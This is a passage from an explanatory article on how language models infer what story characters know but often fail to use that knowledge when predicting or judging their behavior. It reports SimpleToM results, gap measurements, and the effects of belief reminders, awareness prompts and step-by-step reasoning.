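# Reasoning and the gap between inferring and using beliefs in language models

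## Inferring a belief, using it, and the test that separates the two

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others and to reason from them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have that ability, and developmental psychologists later studied it in children. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have tested it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The model reads a short story and answers questions about the characters. Many models correctly state that a character does not know something, but then predict or judge the character's behavior as if the character knew everything the reader knows. Researchers have tried to close this gap by reminding models of their earlier answers, by telling or training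 them to reason at length, and by showing them solved examples. The gains vary widely with the model and the question.

Psychologists' standard tool is the false-belief test. *Applying theory of mind* (Gu, 2024) describes the best-known version, the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a box, and someone moves it to a jar while she is away. To say where Sally thinks the marble is, a child who watched all this must set aside what they know and work from what Sally saw. Most children can do this from around the age of four. Sally's belief has to be false because, if she had seen the move, a child could answer correctly by reporting the marble's real location, without thinking about Sally at all.

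### Stating a belief and using it

Testers usually phrase the Sally-Anne question as "Where will Sally look for her marble?", which combines what Sally believes with what she will do. Other work in psychology separates the two. Ian Apperly distinguishes between inferring another person's perspective, keeping it in memory and using it. Adults make many errors in using it when they follow the instructions of a "director" who cannot see some of the objects the adults can see. Clinical researchers who work with autistic children similarly distinguish explicit theory of mind, which is knowing what others think, from applied theory of mind, which is using that knowledge in a situation.

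Research on language models has adopted both terms. A mental-state question asks directly what a person knows or believes. An applied question doesn't mention the person's knowledge, but answering it correctly requires taking that knowledge into account. Applied questions here are either behavior questions (what will she do next?) or judgment questions (was what she did reasonable?). Most of what people want from an assistant resembles the applied kind. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how a colleague will take an email rarely starts by asking what the colleague has been told.

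An applied question also requires more knowledge than a mental-state question. To predict what a person will do, a model needs some idea of how people behave in shops, offices or hospitals, so it could handle the belief correctly and still fail because it lacks that knowledge. A fair comparison has to use the same story for both questions and require only trivial everyday knowledge.

### Two-sentence stories with a hidden fact

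Gu and colleagues (2026) built a test along those lines, *SimpleToM*, which they first posted in October 2024 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Many earlier story sets for language models reuse the Sally-Anne plot of a moved object, or state what a character perceives with phrases such as "Noor sees" or "Mei does not notice", which reveal much of the answer. The *SimpleToM* stories leave out such phrases, so the model must infer from the situation alone that, for instance, a person cannot know what is in a sealed can.

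Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) wrote the stories from detailed instructions. The first sentence states a fact that would change what a sensible person does. The second describes what the main character ordinarily does in that setting, without mentioning thoughts or feelings. The model then wrote two possible next actions, one likely if the character doesn't know the fact and one likely if the character somehow does. It also varied the seriousness of the fact, so that a bag of potato chips might contain moldy chips, a dead cockroach or several fried rats. The instructions banned giveaway words such as "secret" and "actually", as well as anything a careful person might notice, such as a leak or a smell. Some stories do use verbs such as "knows", but about other characters. In one, a sports therapist knows that a recovery cream contains a banned substance,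 and the question is about the athlete, who hears only praise for the cream.

The stories cover ten everyday reasons for not knowing something.

| Why the person does not know | Example | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers cannot inspect packaged food | Milk that went bad in poor storage | 168 |
| A branded container suggests the wrong contents | Yogurt in a KFC bag | 164 |
| A bag or case hides personal belongings | A new toy in a school bag | 142 |
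| A seller's label makes a false claim | Ordinary fruit with an "organic" label | 139 |
| A healthcare provider conceals a drawback | A drug with unreported side effects | 130 |
| A business has bad practices behind the scenes | A chef who reuses a dirty wok for days | 119 |
| A second-hand seller keeps quiet about a defect | A fridge that sometimes makes a loud noise | 99 |
| Misconduct happens out of sight | Cheating in an exam on another floor | 87 |
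| A lock or password protects the information | A forgotten bill in someone's online account | 62 |
| Clothing covers part of the body | A scar on the stomach | 37 |

Three crowdworkers checked each of 3,600 draft stories. They judged whether the fact departs from what people normally expect, whether the character would be unlikely to notice it, whether only someone unaware of it would be likely to take the first action, and whether only someone aware of it would be likely to take the second. Gu and colleagues discarded a story if any worker answered no on any point. That left 1,147 stories, a little under a third. Each story has three questions, so the full test has 3,441.

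In one story, Mary takes a can of Pringles off a supermarket shelf and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are moldy. The mental-state question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, and the answer is no, because the can is closed. The behavior question is whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold. She will pay, because she doesn't know about the mold. For the judgment question, the model is told that Mary paid and did not report the mold, and it must judge whether this was reasonable. It was, because she had no reason to do anything else.

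Each answer depends on the one before it. A reader who has worked out that Mary does not know about the mold needs only ordinary knowledge of shopping to predict that she will pay, and little more to see that she is not to blame. The wrong answers, that she will report the mold and that paying is unreasonable, both come from assuming that Mary knows what the reader learned in the first sentence of the story.

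In all 1,147 stories, the person is unaware of the hidden fact, so the correct answers are always that the person does not know it, does the ordinary thing, and behaves reasonably. The set has no matching stories in which the person does know.

### Scores without help

Gu and colleagues asked each model the questions separately, with no reminder and no instruction to reason. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine models that were not trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are several generations old, so their scores are a historical baseline and don't describe current systems.

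| Model | Mental state | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |

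OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized that the person was unaware in 95.6% of the stories, but it predicted the right behavior in 49.5% and gave the right judgment in 15.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.9%, 67.0% and 24.9% on the same three questions. Both models had helped write the stories, from instructions stating that the person did not know. Some of the reasoning-trained models in the same study did much better on the applied questions, but the best judgment score among them was only 65.8%.

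The judgment scores are too low to come from random guessing. Each question has two options, so guessing on all 1,147 questions would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. GPT-4o got roughly 175 right, or 15.3%, and reversing every answer would score 84.7%. A model can only be wrong that consistently if something in the story leads it to the wrong option.

The behavior scores give the best clue to what that something is. The story-writers wrote the wrong option by imagining what a person who knew the hidden fact would do. Claude 3 Haiku answered that the person was unaware in 87.2% of the stories, but chose the action of somebody who knew in 76.4%. A child who says Sally will look in the jar makes the same error, answering from their own knowledge instead of the character's. The judgment scores fit this account but are weaker evidence on their own, because "reasonable" is always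 the right answer and a habit of finding fault would also push a model's score far below 50%.

In Meta's Llama family, the judgment error was worse in the larger model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.6%, while the 405B version, about fifty times larger, scored 10.0%. The small model was not reasoning better. Its score looks close to guessing, since in a third of the stories it got the behavior wrong and then the judgment right, which makes little sense as a line of thought. The large model's judgments of what the person should have done consistently failed to account for the person's ignorance.

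GPT-4o's 49.5% on behavior is also near chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model was guessing, because behavior scores differed widely between the ten settings. In the healthcare stories, they came close to the mental-state scores across models. Gu and colleagues suggest this may be because safety training had made the models more alert around drugs and medicine. Even in these stories, the models made wrong judgments. A model would correctly predict that the athlete buys the recovery cream and then call the purchase unreasonable.

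### Is "reasonable" a fair word?

The judgment question is ambiguous because "reasonable" can mean sensible given what the person knew or sensible given the facts. Buying moldy chips is not sensible given the facts, so a model that answers "not reasonable" may understand what Mary knew and be using the second sense.

Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They replaced "not reasonable" with a more specific criticism, such as "irresponsible". They added a third option, "implausible". They also rewrote the question to ask whether the person was wrong to choose one action over the other, or whether that choice was wrong or reasonable. None of the three models scored above 30% with any of these versions.

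This rules out the possibility that a single word produced the result. Some ambiguity remains, since "wrong" can be taken in the same two senses as "reasonable". The alternatives also kept the contrast between the two actions, and in several of them the person "chose" to pay and not to report the moldy chips. Read strictly, "chose" hints that the person considered both actions and so knew about the mold, and a model that inferred this from the wording would be partly justified.

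The behavior question does not have this problem, because it contains no word of praise or blame and mentions reporting the mold only as one of two possible next steps. Models still scored 29 to 64 points lower on it than they did on the mental-state question. So the gap does not depend on the meaning of "reasonable", although some of the extra drop from behavior to judgment might.

The evidence on how people answer these questions is thin. Gu and colleagues took 50 stories, five from each setting, and collected one crowdworker's answer to each of the 150 questions. People did well on all three kinds of question, and their accuracy dropped much less from mental state to judgment than the models' did. But with only 50 answers per kind, these scores are imprecise. If people got 45 right, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The filter had also already removed any story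 on which a crowdworker disputed what an unaware person would do, which partly guaranteed good human scores on the behavior question. It did not affect the judgment question in this way, because none of the four checks covered whether the behavior was reasonable. The baseline is enough to show that ordinary readers score well above GPT-4o's 15.3%, but not whether a model at 90% is better or worse than people.

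### Measuring the gap

The inference-use gap is a model's accuracy on mental-state questions minus its accuracy on applied questions about the same stories. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, give it as a formula. With M for mental-state accuracy and A for applied accuracy:

gap = M − A

For GPT-4o the gap is 95.6 − 49.5 = 46.1 percentage points on behavior and 95.6 − 15.3 = 80.3 points on judgment. Saxena and colleagues advise researchers to report M and A next to the gap, since a model that is bad at both kinds of question can have a gap near zero. GPT-3.5 comes close to this, with a judgment gap of only 7.4 points, the smallest in the table, because it got barely a third of the mental-state questions right. A single average over all the questions is even less informative. When Saxena and colleagues reran the test, Llama 3.1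 8B averaged 51.5%, but it scored 99.4% on mental state, 28.9% on behavior and 26.2% on judgment.

Those numbers differ considerably from the 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% in the original study, for nominally the same model. The two studies also scored answers differently. Gu and colleagues had the model write the letter of its answer, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the available answers and counted the more probable one as its choice. The gap on behavior appears under both methods, but its size depends on the method, so a gain from some kind of help can only be judged against a baseline scored the same way.

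The size of the gap also depends on the stories. Across three fairly small models, Saxena and colleagues found gaps of 21.0 to 71.9 points on the two-sentence stories when they pooled behavior and judgment. On OpenToM, an older set of longer stories, the gaps ran from −0.8 to 8.5 points. On DynToM, which follows mental states as they change over time, one model scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions, even though they look harder. Neither set pairs the two kinds of question as closely as the two-sentence stories do. In OpenToM, for instance, the mental-state questions are about a character's attitude, while the applied questions are about beliefs and take several steps. The small gaps are therefore weak evidence against the large ones, but they are a reason not to treat a gap of 46 or 80 points as a general property of a model.

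To compare different kinds of help, it is useful to know how much of the gap each one removes. The share of the gap closed is the gain in applied accuracy, divided by the gap before the help. If A′ is applied accuracy with the help:

share closed = (A′ − A) / (M − A)

A minor experiment in the original study shows how this works. Gu and colleagues told GPT-4o to take on various personas, including a factory worker who distrusts the COVID-19 vaccine. With that persona, its behavior score rose from 49.5% to 55.8%, a gain of 6.3 points, or about 14% of the original 46.1-point gap between mental-state and behavior accuracy. Its mental-state accuracy also fell, from 95.6% to 93.1%, so the gap narrowed by 8.8 points in all. Comparing only the gaps would overstate the persona's benefit, because 2.5 of those points came from GPT-4o getting worse at identifying what people know.

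## Reminding a model of what it said a person knows

A belief reminder closed 72% of GPT-4o's gap on behavior, compared with about 14% for the factory-worker persona. The tester puts the mental-state question and the model's earlier answer to it into the prompt, then asks the applied question. This adds no information the model could not produce itself, so the reminder should raise the score if the model fails because it does not use its answer on the next question, but not if it fails because it cannot work out what Mary knows.

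### How the reminder works

Gu and colleagues followed the same procedure for every story:

1. Show the model the story, ask the mental-state question and record the letter of its answer.
2. Write a new prompt with the story, the mental-state question, its two options and the recorded letter, whether that letter is right or wrong.
3. Add the behavior or judgment question with its own two options, and ask for a letter only.

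For the story about Mary, the new prompt opens with an instruction to choose option A or B, then gives the story's two sentences. It then includes the question of whether Mary is likely to be aware of the moldy chips, with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B, and the model's earlier answer, A. It ends by asking whether Mary will pay for the chips or report them.

"Reminder" is a loose word here, since a language model keeps no memory between separate runs. The run that answers the behavior question has no access to the model's answer about Mary's awareness unless that answer is pasted into the prompt. Without it, the model has to work out what Mary knows and apply it before it produces a single letter. Pasting in the answer removes the first step. The prompt does not identify the answer as the model's own, spell out that Mary is unaware, or ask the model to use the answer, and it leaves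 no room for written reasoning.

### Gains on behavior and judgment

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the eight models that Gu and colleagues tested, with the share of the gap closed.

| Model | Behavior alone | With reminder | Share closed | Judgment alone | With reminder | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 16% | 29.1 | 53.0 | 323% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5 | 59.8 | 43% | 54.6 | 27.2 | −82% |
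| Claude 3 Haiku | 23.6 | 61.1 | 59% | 16.7 | 30.7 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2 | 89.5 | 79% | 10.0 | 25.8 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 82.8 | 72% | 15.3 | 42.2 | 33% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.4 | 93.5 | 86% | 9.6 | 41.3 | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 63.0 | 90.1 | 81% | 19.5 | 54.0 | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 96.9 | 97% | 24.9 | 84.1 | 81% |

For GPT-4o, whose mental-state accuracy was 95.6%, the calculation is:

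behavior: (82.8 − 49.5) / (95.6 − 49.5) = 33.3 / 46.1 = 72%

judgment: (42.2 − 15.3) / (95.6 − 15.3) = 26.9 / 80.3 = 33%

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a mental-state accuracy of 97.9%, it is:

behavior: (96.9 − 67.0) / (97.9 − 67.0) = 29.9 / 30.9 = 97%

judgment: (84.1 − 24.9) / (97.9 − 24.9) = 59.2 / 73.0 = 81%

Behavior scores rose for all eight models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.9%, which is about as high as it could get by relying on its own answer in every story, since about 2% of those answers were wrong.

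On judgment, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended well above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o nearly tripled its score but was still wrong more often than right. Gu and colleagues describe the gains on judgment as much more modest than those on behavior. That is true of the share of the gap closed, but four of the eight models gained more points on judgment than on behavior. Two of those four, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had started so low that more than half of their judgment gap remained.

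The same scores give a minimum for how often a model failed to use a correct answer in its prompt. GPT-4o's reminder was correct in 95.6% of the stories, but GPT-4o predicted the right behavior in only 82.8%. So in at least 12.8% of the stories, the prompt correctly said what the person was aware of, and GPT-4o still chose the action of somebody who knew. The minimum is 53.4% for GPT-4o's judgments and 72% for Llama 3.1 405B's.

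Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that did worse on judgment with a reminder, falling from 54.6% to 27.2%. Its unaided score had looked close to guessing, so the reminder replaced near-random answers with mostly wrong ones. This left it close to the 25.8% of a much larger model in the same family. The reminder may have lowered the score because it repeats the alarming fact from the first sentence of the story, or because its "No" resembles "Not reasonable" in the judgment options. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and the fall depends on the scoring method. Saxena and colleagues compared answer probabilities and saw the same model's judgment score rise from 26.2% to 34.0% with a reminder. The two methods' scores are much closer with a reminder than without one.

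### Separating the cue from the answer

A reminder gives the model its earlier answer about who is aware of what, and it also signals that awareness may be relevant. Either could produce the gains, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

Gu and colleagues' experiments with system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the user's question, help to separate the two. They used a general prompt to tell three models to consider all explicit and implicit aspects of the input, including everyone's mental state. A second version added the example "think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of." Neither version included the mental-state question or its answer.

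| Model and question | No help | General instruction | Awareness instruction | Belief reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behavior | 49.5 | 47.3 | 68.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, behavior | 58.2 | 64.5 | 83.3 | 89.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behavior | 67.0 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o, judgment | 15.3 | 14.9 | 20.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judgment | 10.0 | 9.9 | 15.4 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgment | 24.9 | 27.1 | 52.2 | 84.1 |

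The general instruction barely helped. Behavior scores changed by −2.2 to +6.3 points. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so only the 6.3-point gain for Llama 3.1 405B is likely to be real. "Mental state" may be too broad a hint, because it also covers feelings, wishes and intentions and doesn't point to a missing piece of knowledge.

The instruction that mentioned awareness raised behavior scores by 19.1 to 25.1 points, which is 57% to 80% of the full reminder's gain for the same models. It contained no information about Mary or the mold, so once alerted, the models could supply much of the missing information themselves. On judgment, the instruction produced only 19% to 46% of the reminder's gain, or about 5 points for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

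The remaining effect should not all be credited to the answer, because the question in a reminder may also contribute. The question names the person and quotes the fact that the person may not know, whereas the awareness instruction is the same for every story. A cleaner test would show a model the question without the answer.

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) ran that test on typed decision models, which receive a situation, a question and a fixed list of options, and return a choice with a probability for each option instead of writing text. On 200 behavior questions from the two-sentence stories, Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, scored 65.0% without help. Adding the awareness question alone raised the score to 80.5%, and adding Jev's own answer to it raised the score to 88.5%. The unanswered question therefore accounts for 15.5 of the 23.5 points gained, about two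 thirds, which is in line with the estimate from the system prompts.

The result for Jev does not hold for decision models in general. Chung and colleagues tested four others on the same questions pooled with 200 from BigToM, an older story set. The full reminder lowered accuracy in three of them, by as much as 10.25 points. It raised accuracy by 3 points in the fourth, which did slightly better with the question alone. Chung and colleagues did not test judgment, where the system-prompt results suggest that the cue accounts for less of the effect.

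The person is unaware in all of the two-sentence stories, so the correct reminder is always "No". When Chung and colleagues substituted a fixed "No" for Jev's own answers, all 200 of its choices stayed the same. The 8 points that came with the answer are therefore not evidence that Jev used an inference about the particular person rather than reacting to a "No" in the prompt.

### Why judgment lags behind behavior

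If the prompt already includes the fact that Mary doesn't know the chips are moldy, a model needs one more inference to predict that she will pay for them. Judging her behavior takes two more inferences, because the model must work out what a person in her position would sensibly do and then compare what she did with that standard rather than with the condition of the chips. The reminder states what Mary knows but not which standard to use.

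The extra step gives a model another chance to make an error, but this alone cannot explain scores below 50%. With a reminder, Claude 3 Opus predicted the right behavior in 93.5% of the stories but gave the right judgment in only 41.3%. In at least 52% of the stories, it predicted the ordinary action and, when asked separately, called it unreasonable. The most likely cause is still the hidden fact, which makes the action look like a mistake to anyone who knows it.

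The double meaning of "reasonable" could also lower scores. A model that takes the word to mean "sensible given the facts" would have no reason to change its judgment when told that Mary was unaware. But with the reminder, judgment scores rose by 14 to 59 points in the six larger or newer models in the table, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models did then treat ignorance as an excuse in many stories. A fixed reading of the word can therefore explain some of the remaining errors, but not all of the original gap.

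A model can consider what a person is aware of and still misjudge that person's behavior. In one story, William has a large, infected spider bite on his lower stomach. A coworker invites him to a beach volleyball tournament, expects him to accept with enthusiasm, and does not suggest seeing a doctor. Gu and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether the coworker's behavior was reasonable, and told it to write out its reasoning and think about what each person was aware of. It wrote that the story does not state whether the coworker knows about the bite, then judged that expecting enthusiasm was unreasonable either way.

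Gu and colleagues then reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its earlier answer that the coworker was probably unaware. The model now started from the premise that the coworker didn't know, reasoned that people invite colleagues to company events without knowing about their health, and called the behavior reasonable. The instruction alone had led it to raise the question of whether the coworker knew but not to answer it. The reminder supplied the answer. This is a single example, chosen as an illustration, but it is consistent with the scores, in which combining the reminder with written reasoning raised all three models tested above 90% on judgment.

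It is unclear why a bare reminder was nearly enough for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for the other models. Claude 3 Opus recognized ignorance just as well, scoring 98.3% to Sonnet's 97.9%. With the reminder, Opus scored only 3.4 points lower on predicting behavior, but the two models were 43 points apart on judgment. How well a model predicts behavior from a reminder is evidently a poor guide to whether it will judge fairly from one.

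### When the model's own answer is wrong

The tester pastes in whatever the model answered, so a reminder can also repeat a mistake. If a model wrongly answered that Mary knows about the mold, it could sensibly conclude that she will report it and that paying would be unreasonable, but both conclusions count as errors. A model that used its reminders perfectly would therefore score the same on the applied questions as on the mental-state question.

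This matters little for most of the models. GPT-3.5 is the exception because it answered the mental-state question correctly in only 36.5% of the stories. In the other 63.5%, it was reminded of its own wrong answer, that the person was aware of the hidden fact. Its behavior score rose only from 7.6% to 12.2%.

Wrong reminders only partly explain that small gain. GPT-3.5 had a correct reminder in about 419 stories and predicted the right behavior in about 140. Even if all 140 were among the 419, it still failed in two thirds of the stories where its reminder was correct. It was therefore weak at using the belief as well as at inferring it.

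GPT-3.5's judgment score rose much more, from 29.1% to 53.0%, but using what the person knows cannot explain the whole gain. The new score is higher than the model's mental-state score, so in at least 16.5% of the stories GPT-3.5 must have called the action reasonable even though its prompt stated that the person knew about the problem. Guessing could also produce a score of about 53%. The model's share of the gap closed, 323%, is meaningless because the original gap was only 7.4 points and the gain did not depend on the model applying its answers correctly.

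Chung and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong answer more directly by giving Jev the opposite of what it had answered. On the two-sentence stories, its score fell from 88.5% to 75.5%. That is 5 points lower than with the awareness question alone but 10.5 points higher than with no help, so raising the subject of awareness helped Jev more than the misleading answer hurt it.

### Asking the right question first

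Users can produce the same effect in an ordinary chat, where earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation. In Gu's example, a story about defective yogurt, GPT-4o in ChatGPT predicted and judged a person's behavior wrongly unless the user first asked whether the person knew about the defect.

But the user can ask that question only if they know that awareness is the issue, whose awareness matters and which fact the person may have missed. This is easy in the two-sentence stories because each has only one hidden fact. A long email thread may involve dozens of facts and several people, and identifying the fact a colleague hasn't heard is a large part of understanding the situation. Gu argues that a robust model should apply what it can infer about other people without such prompting. The awareness instruction comes closer to that because a developer can write it once for every conversation,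 but GPT-4o still scored 68.6% on behavior and 20.5% on judgment with it.

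## Asking a model to reason step by step

In most of the tests so far, the model could answer only with a single letter, so it had no written reasoning to draw on. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs it to write out its reasoning first. This can affect the answer because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. If the model writes that Mary cannot see into a sealed can, that sentence becomes part of the text it uses to produce its answer, much like a belief reminder. But a general instruction to reason doesn't guarantee that the model will write that sentence.

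### Choosing whom to help

Zhou, Madaan and colleagues encountered this problem in *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023), a year before the two-sentence stories appeared. They turned about 500 stories from ToMi, a 2019 set of Sally-Anne stories generated from templates, into a test called Thinking for Doing.

In one story, Owen leaves the room while a suit is in the cupboard, and Nathan then moves it to a basket. The original question is where Owen will look for the suit. Zhou and colleagues added a sentence saying that Nathan and Owen both plan to use the suit soon, so a model can't succeed by picking the only person who needs it. They also replaced the question with one asking who would benefit most from receiving helpful information. The new question does not mention the suit, its location or anyone's beliefs. The options are the characters' names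 and "None of the above", and the right answer is Owen.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in mid-2023.

| | Where will he look? | Who needs information? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74 | 15 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 87 | 16 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 87 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 93 | 50 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 26 |
| People | 100 | 90 |

Part of the drop comes from having more options, which lowers the score expected from guessing. This does not explain why GPT-3.5 and the smaller of Google's two PaLM 2 models scored well below 26%. People found the questions easy. Twenty raters without special training answered about 80 of them, and at least 17 raters agreed on each one.

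To find out which step was hard, Zhou and colleagues collected the raters' explanations and turned the steps in them into hints for the models:

- **The topic:** the helpful information is about an item's location.
- **The belief:** Owen will look for the suit in the cupboard.
- **Background assumptions:** both containers are in the same room, and nobody leaves unless the story mentions it.

The topic and belief hints raised scores a great deal, in the best cases to near the human level, but the background assumptions made little difference. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models could draw the necessary inference but had trouble finding it among the other inferences a story allows.

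The topic hint is the best evidence for this because it contains nothing about what Owen believes. The belief hint is harder to interpret because it both supplies the inference and draws attention to it. The topic hint result resembles the later result for Jev, where most of the help came from the awareness question alone.

### Foresee and Reflect

Zhou and colleagues then designed a prompt, Foresee and Reflect, to lead a model to the right inference without a hint about the particular story. It contains a form for the model to fill in, with the same entries for each character:

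1. Write what this person is likely to do next.
2. Name up to three difficulties the person may run into.
3. After each difficulty, state whether providing information now would help.
4. Once every character is covered, weigh the entries and choose an answer.

A model might write that Owen will go to fetch the suit and find the cupboard empty, and that telling him about the basket would help. The form never mentions belief or knowledge, but Owen's false belief comes up because it interferes with his plan.

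GPT-4's score rose from 50.2% to 71.4%, and the other models gained 12 to 18 points. With GPT-4's 93% on the original question as the mental-state score, the prompt closed about half of the gap:

(71.4 − 50.2) / (93 − 50.2) = 21.2 / 42.8 = 50%

That figure is rough, because the two questions have different numbers of options. The usual instruction to reason step by step helped much less, as did two other prompts, Tree-of-Thought and Self-Ask. Tree-of-Thought had the model imagine three experts who share their reasoning and drop out when they find a mistake. Self-Ask had the model write and answer its own follow-up questions.

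Removing either half of the form lowered GPT-4's score, to 53.2% without the predictions about the future and to 59.7% without the questions about whether information would help. Written reasoning can evidently also mislead a model. When Zhou and colleagues inserted irrelevant predictions, such as a character going to bed for no reason, GPT-4's score fell to 42%, below its score with no help at all.

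The form also fits this test closely, because the question is who would benefit from helpful information and the form has the model consider whether information would help each person. To see whether the gain depended on that fit or on the ToMi templates, Zhou and colleagues used three sets of 100 altered stories. The table gives GPT-4's scores.

| Alteration | Step by step | Tree-of-Thought | Self-Ask | Foresee and Reflect |
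|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two items move, in two rooms | 71 | 29 | 33 | 56 |
| Three people are involved with one item | 36 | 34 | 60 | 95 |
| One item moves among four containers | 79 | 76 | 63 | 100 |

The prompt did very well on two of the sets. In the example for the three-person stories, two people leave before the item's last move and both need help, so it helps to consider each character in turn. But on the two-room stories, GPT-4 did 15 points worse with the form than with plain step-by-step reasoning. In the example for that set, each person has a false belief about one item, but they plan to use only one of the two items. A form that collects possible difficulties might lead the model to give too much weight to the item nobody needs. That is only a guess, and the PaLM 2 models scored 87% and 92% on these stories with the same form.

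Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 20 stories that involve a faux pas instead of a moved object. In each story, somebody unintentionally makes a hurtful or embarrassing remark, and GPT-4 had to choose whom to support emotionally. It scored 31% without help, 39% with step-by-step reasoning and 76% with Foresee and Reflect. Twenty stories are too few for a precise estimate, but a gain of 45 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

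### General reasoning and reasoning about awareness

The two-sentence stories allow a more direct test because the same model answers a mental-state question about each story. Gu and colleagues compared two chain-of-thought prompts. The generic prompt told the model to think step by step, explain its reasoning and end with the letter of its answer. The awareness prompt added one sentence: "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of." They also combined the awareness prompt with a belief reminder.

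| Model and question | No help | Generic reasoning | Awareness prompt | Awareness prompt and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behavior | 49.5 | 62.8 | 87.4 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, behavior | 58.2 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 94.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behavior | 67.0 | 77.2 | 92.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o, judgment | 15.3 | 39.2 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judgment | 10.0 | 35.2 | 79.9 | 90.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgment | 24.9 | 39.4 | 77.8 | 96.5 |

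Generic reasoning closed 29% of GPT-4o's gap on behavior and 33% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Llama 3.1 405B's score fell by one point, which is within the margin of error. On judgment, all three models gained 14.5 to 25.2 points but stayed below 40% accuracy on a question with two options, so they still chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

With the extra sentence about awareness, the three models closed 74% to 83% of the gap on behavior and 72% to 89% on judgment. All three then scored well above chance on judgment, whereas only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done so with a bare reminder.

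Nearly the same sentence in the system prompt had much less effect without written reasoning. Comparing the gains on judgment shows how much the sentence and the written reasoning depend on each other.

| Model | Awareness instruction only | Generic reasoning only | Awareness prompt (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +5.2 | +23.9 | +71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +5.4 | +25.2 | +69.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +27.3 | +14.5 | +52.9 |

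For GPT-4o, the separate gains from the instruction and the reasoning add up to 29.1 points, but using both together produced a gain of 71.4 points. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the system prompt also mentioned mental states in general, but this difference in wording is unlikely to explain the extra 42 points. The combined gain is probably larger because a judgment takes several steps. The instruction supplies a starting point, and the written reasoning gives the model room for the rest. On behavior, where fewer steps separate the belief from the answer, the combined gain is roughly the sum of the separate gains for Llama 3.1 405B and less than the sum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

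Adding the reminder brought the average over all three kinds of question to 94.4% for Llama 3.1 405B, 94.6% for GPT-4o and 97.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These averages include the unaided mental-state scores. Gu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the stories are sound, since a model could hardly score 97% if many of the answers were wrong or ambiguous. They also take it as a sign that the models are fragile, because they needed both a hint about the type of task and a question about the particular story.

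The test may overstate how much the better prompts help, for two reasons. Gu and colleagues tried many prompts and combinations and picked the most effective, apparently using the same stories, which tends to exaggerate their advantage. More seriously, no main character in the set knows the hidden fact, so a prompt that only made models more likely to say people are unaware would raise the scores, even if it led to mistakes about people who do know. Other story sets include characters who know the fact, and the results on those sets are more reassuring.

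### Where the reasoning goes wrong

One of GPT-4o's answers shows that a model can reason at length and still make its original mistake. Emily has a rare, extremely venomous snake hidden in her heavy-duty toolbox. Her neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. The neighbor will either offer to help carry it or keep a safe distance and alert animal control. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep a safe distance and alert animal control.

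With the generic prompt it proceeded as follows:

1. It noted that the toolbox contains a venomous snake.
2. It noted that the neighbor sees Emily carrying the toolbox.
3. It inferred that, since there is a dangerous snake in the toolbox, the neighbor's main concern would be safety.
4. It compared the two options and chose animal control as the safer and more logical one.

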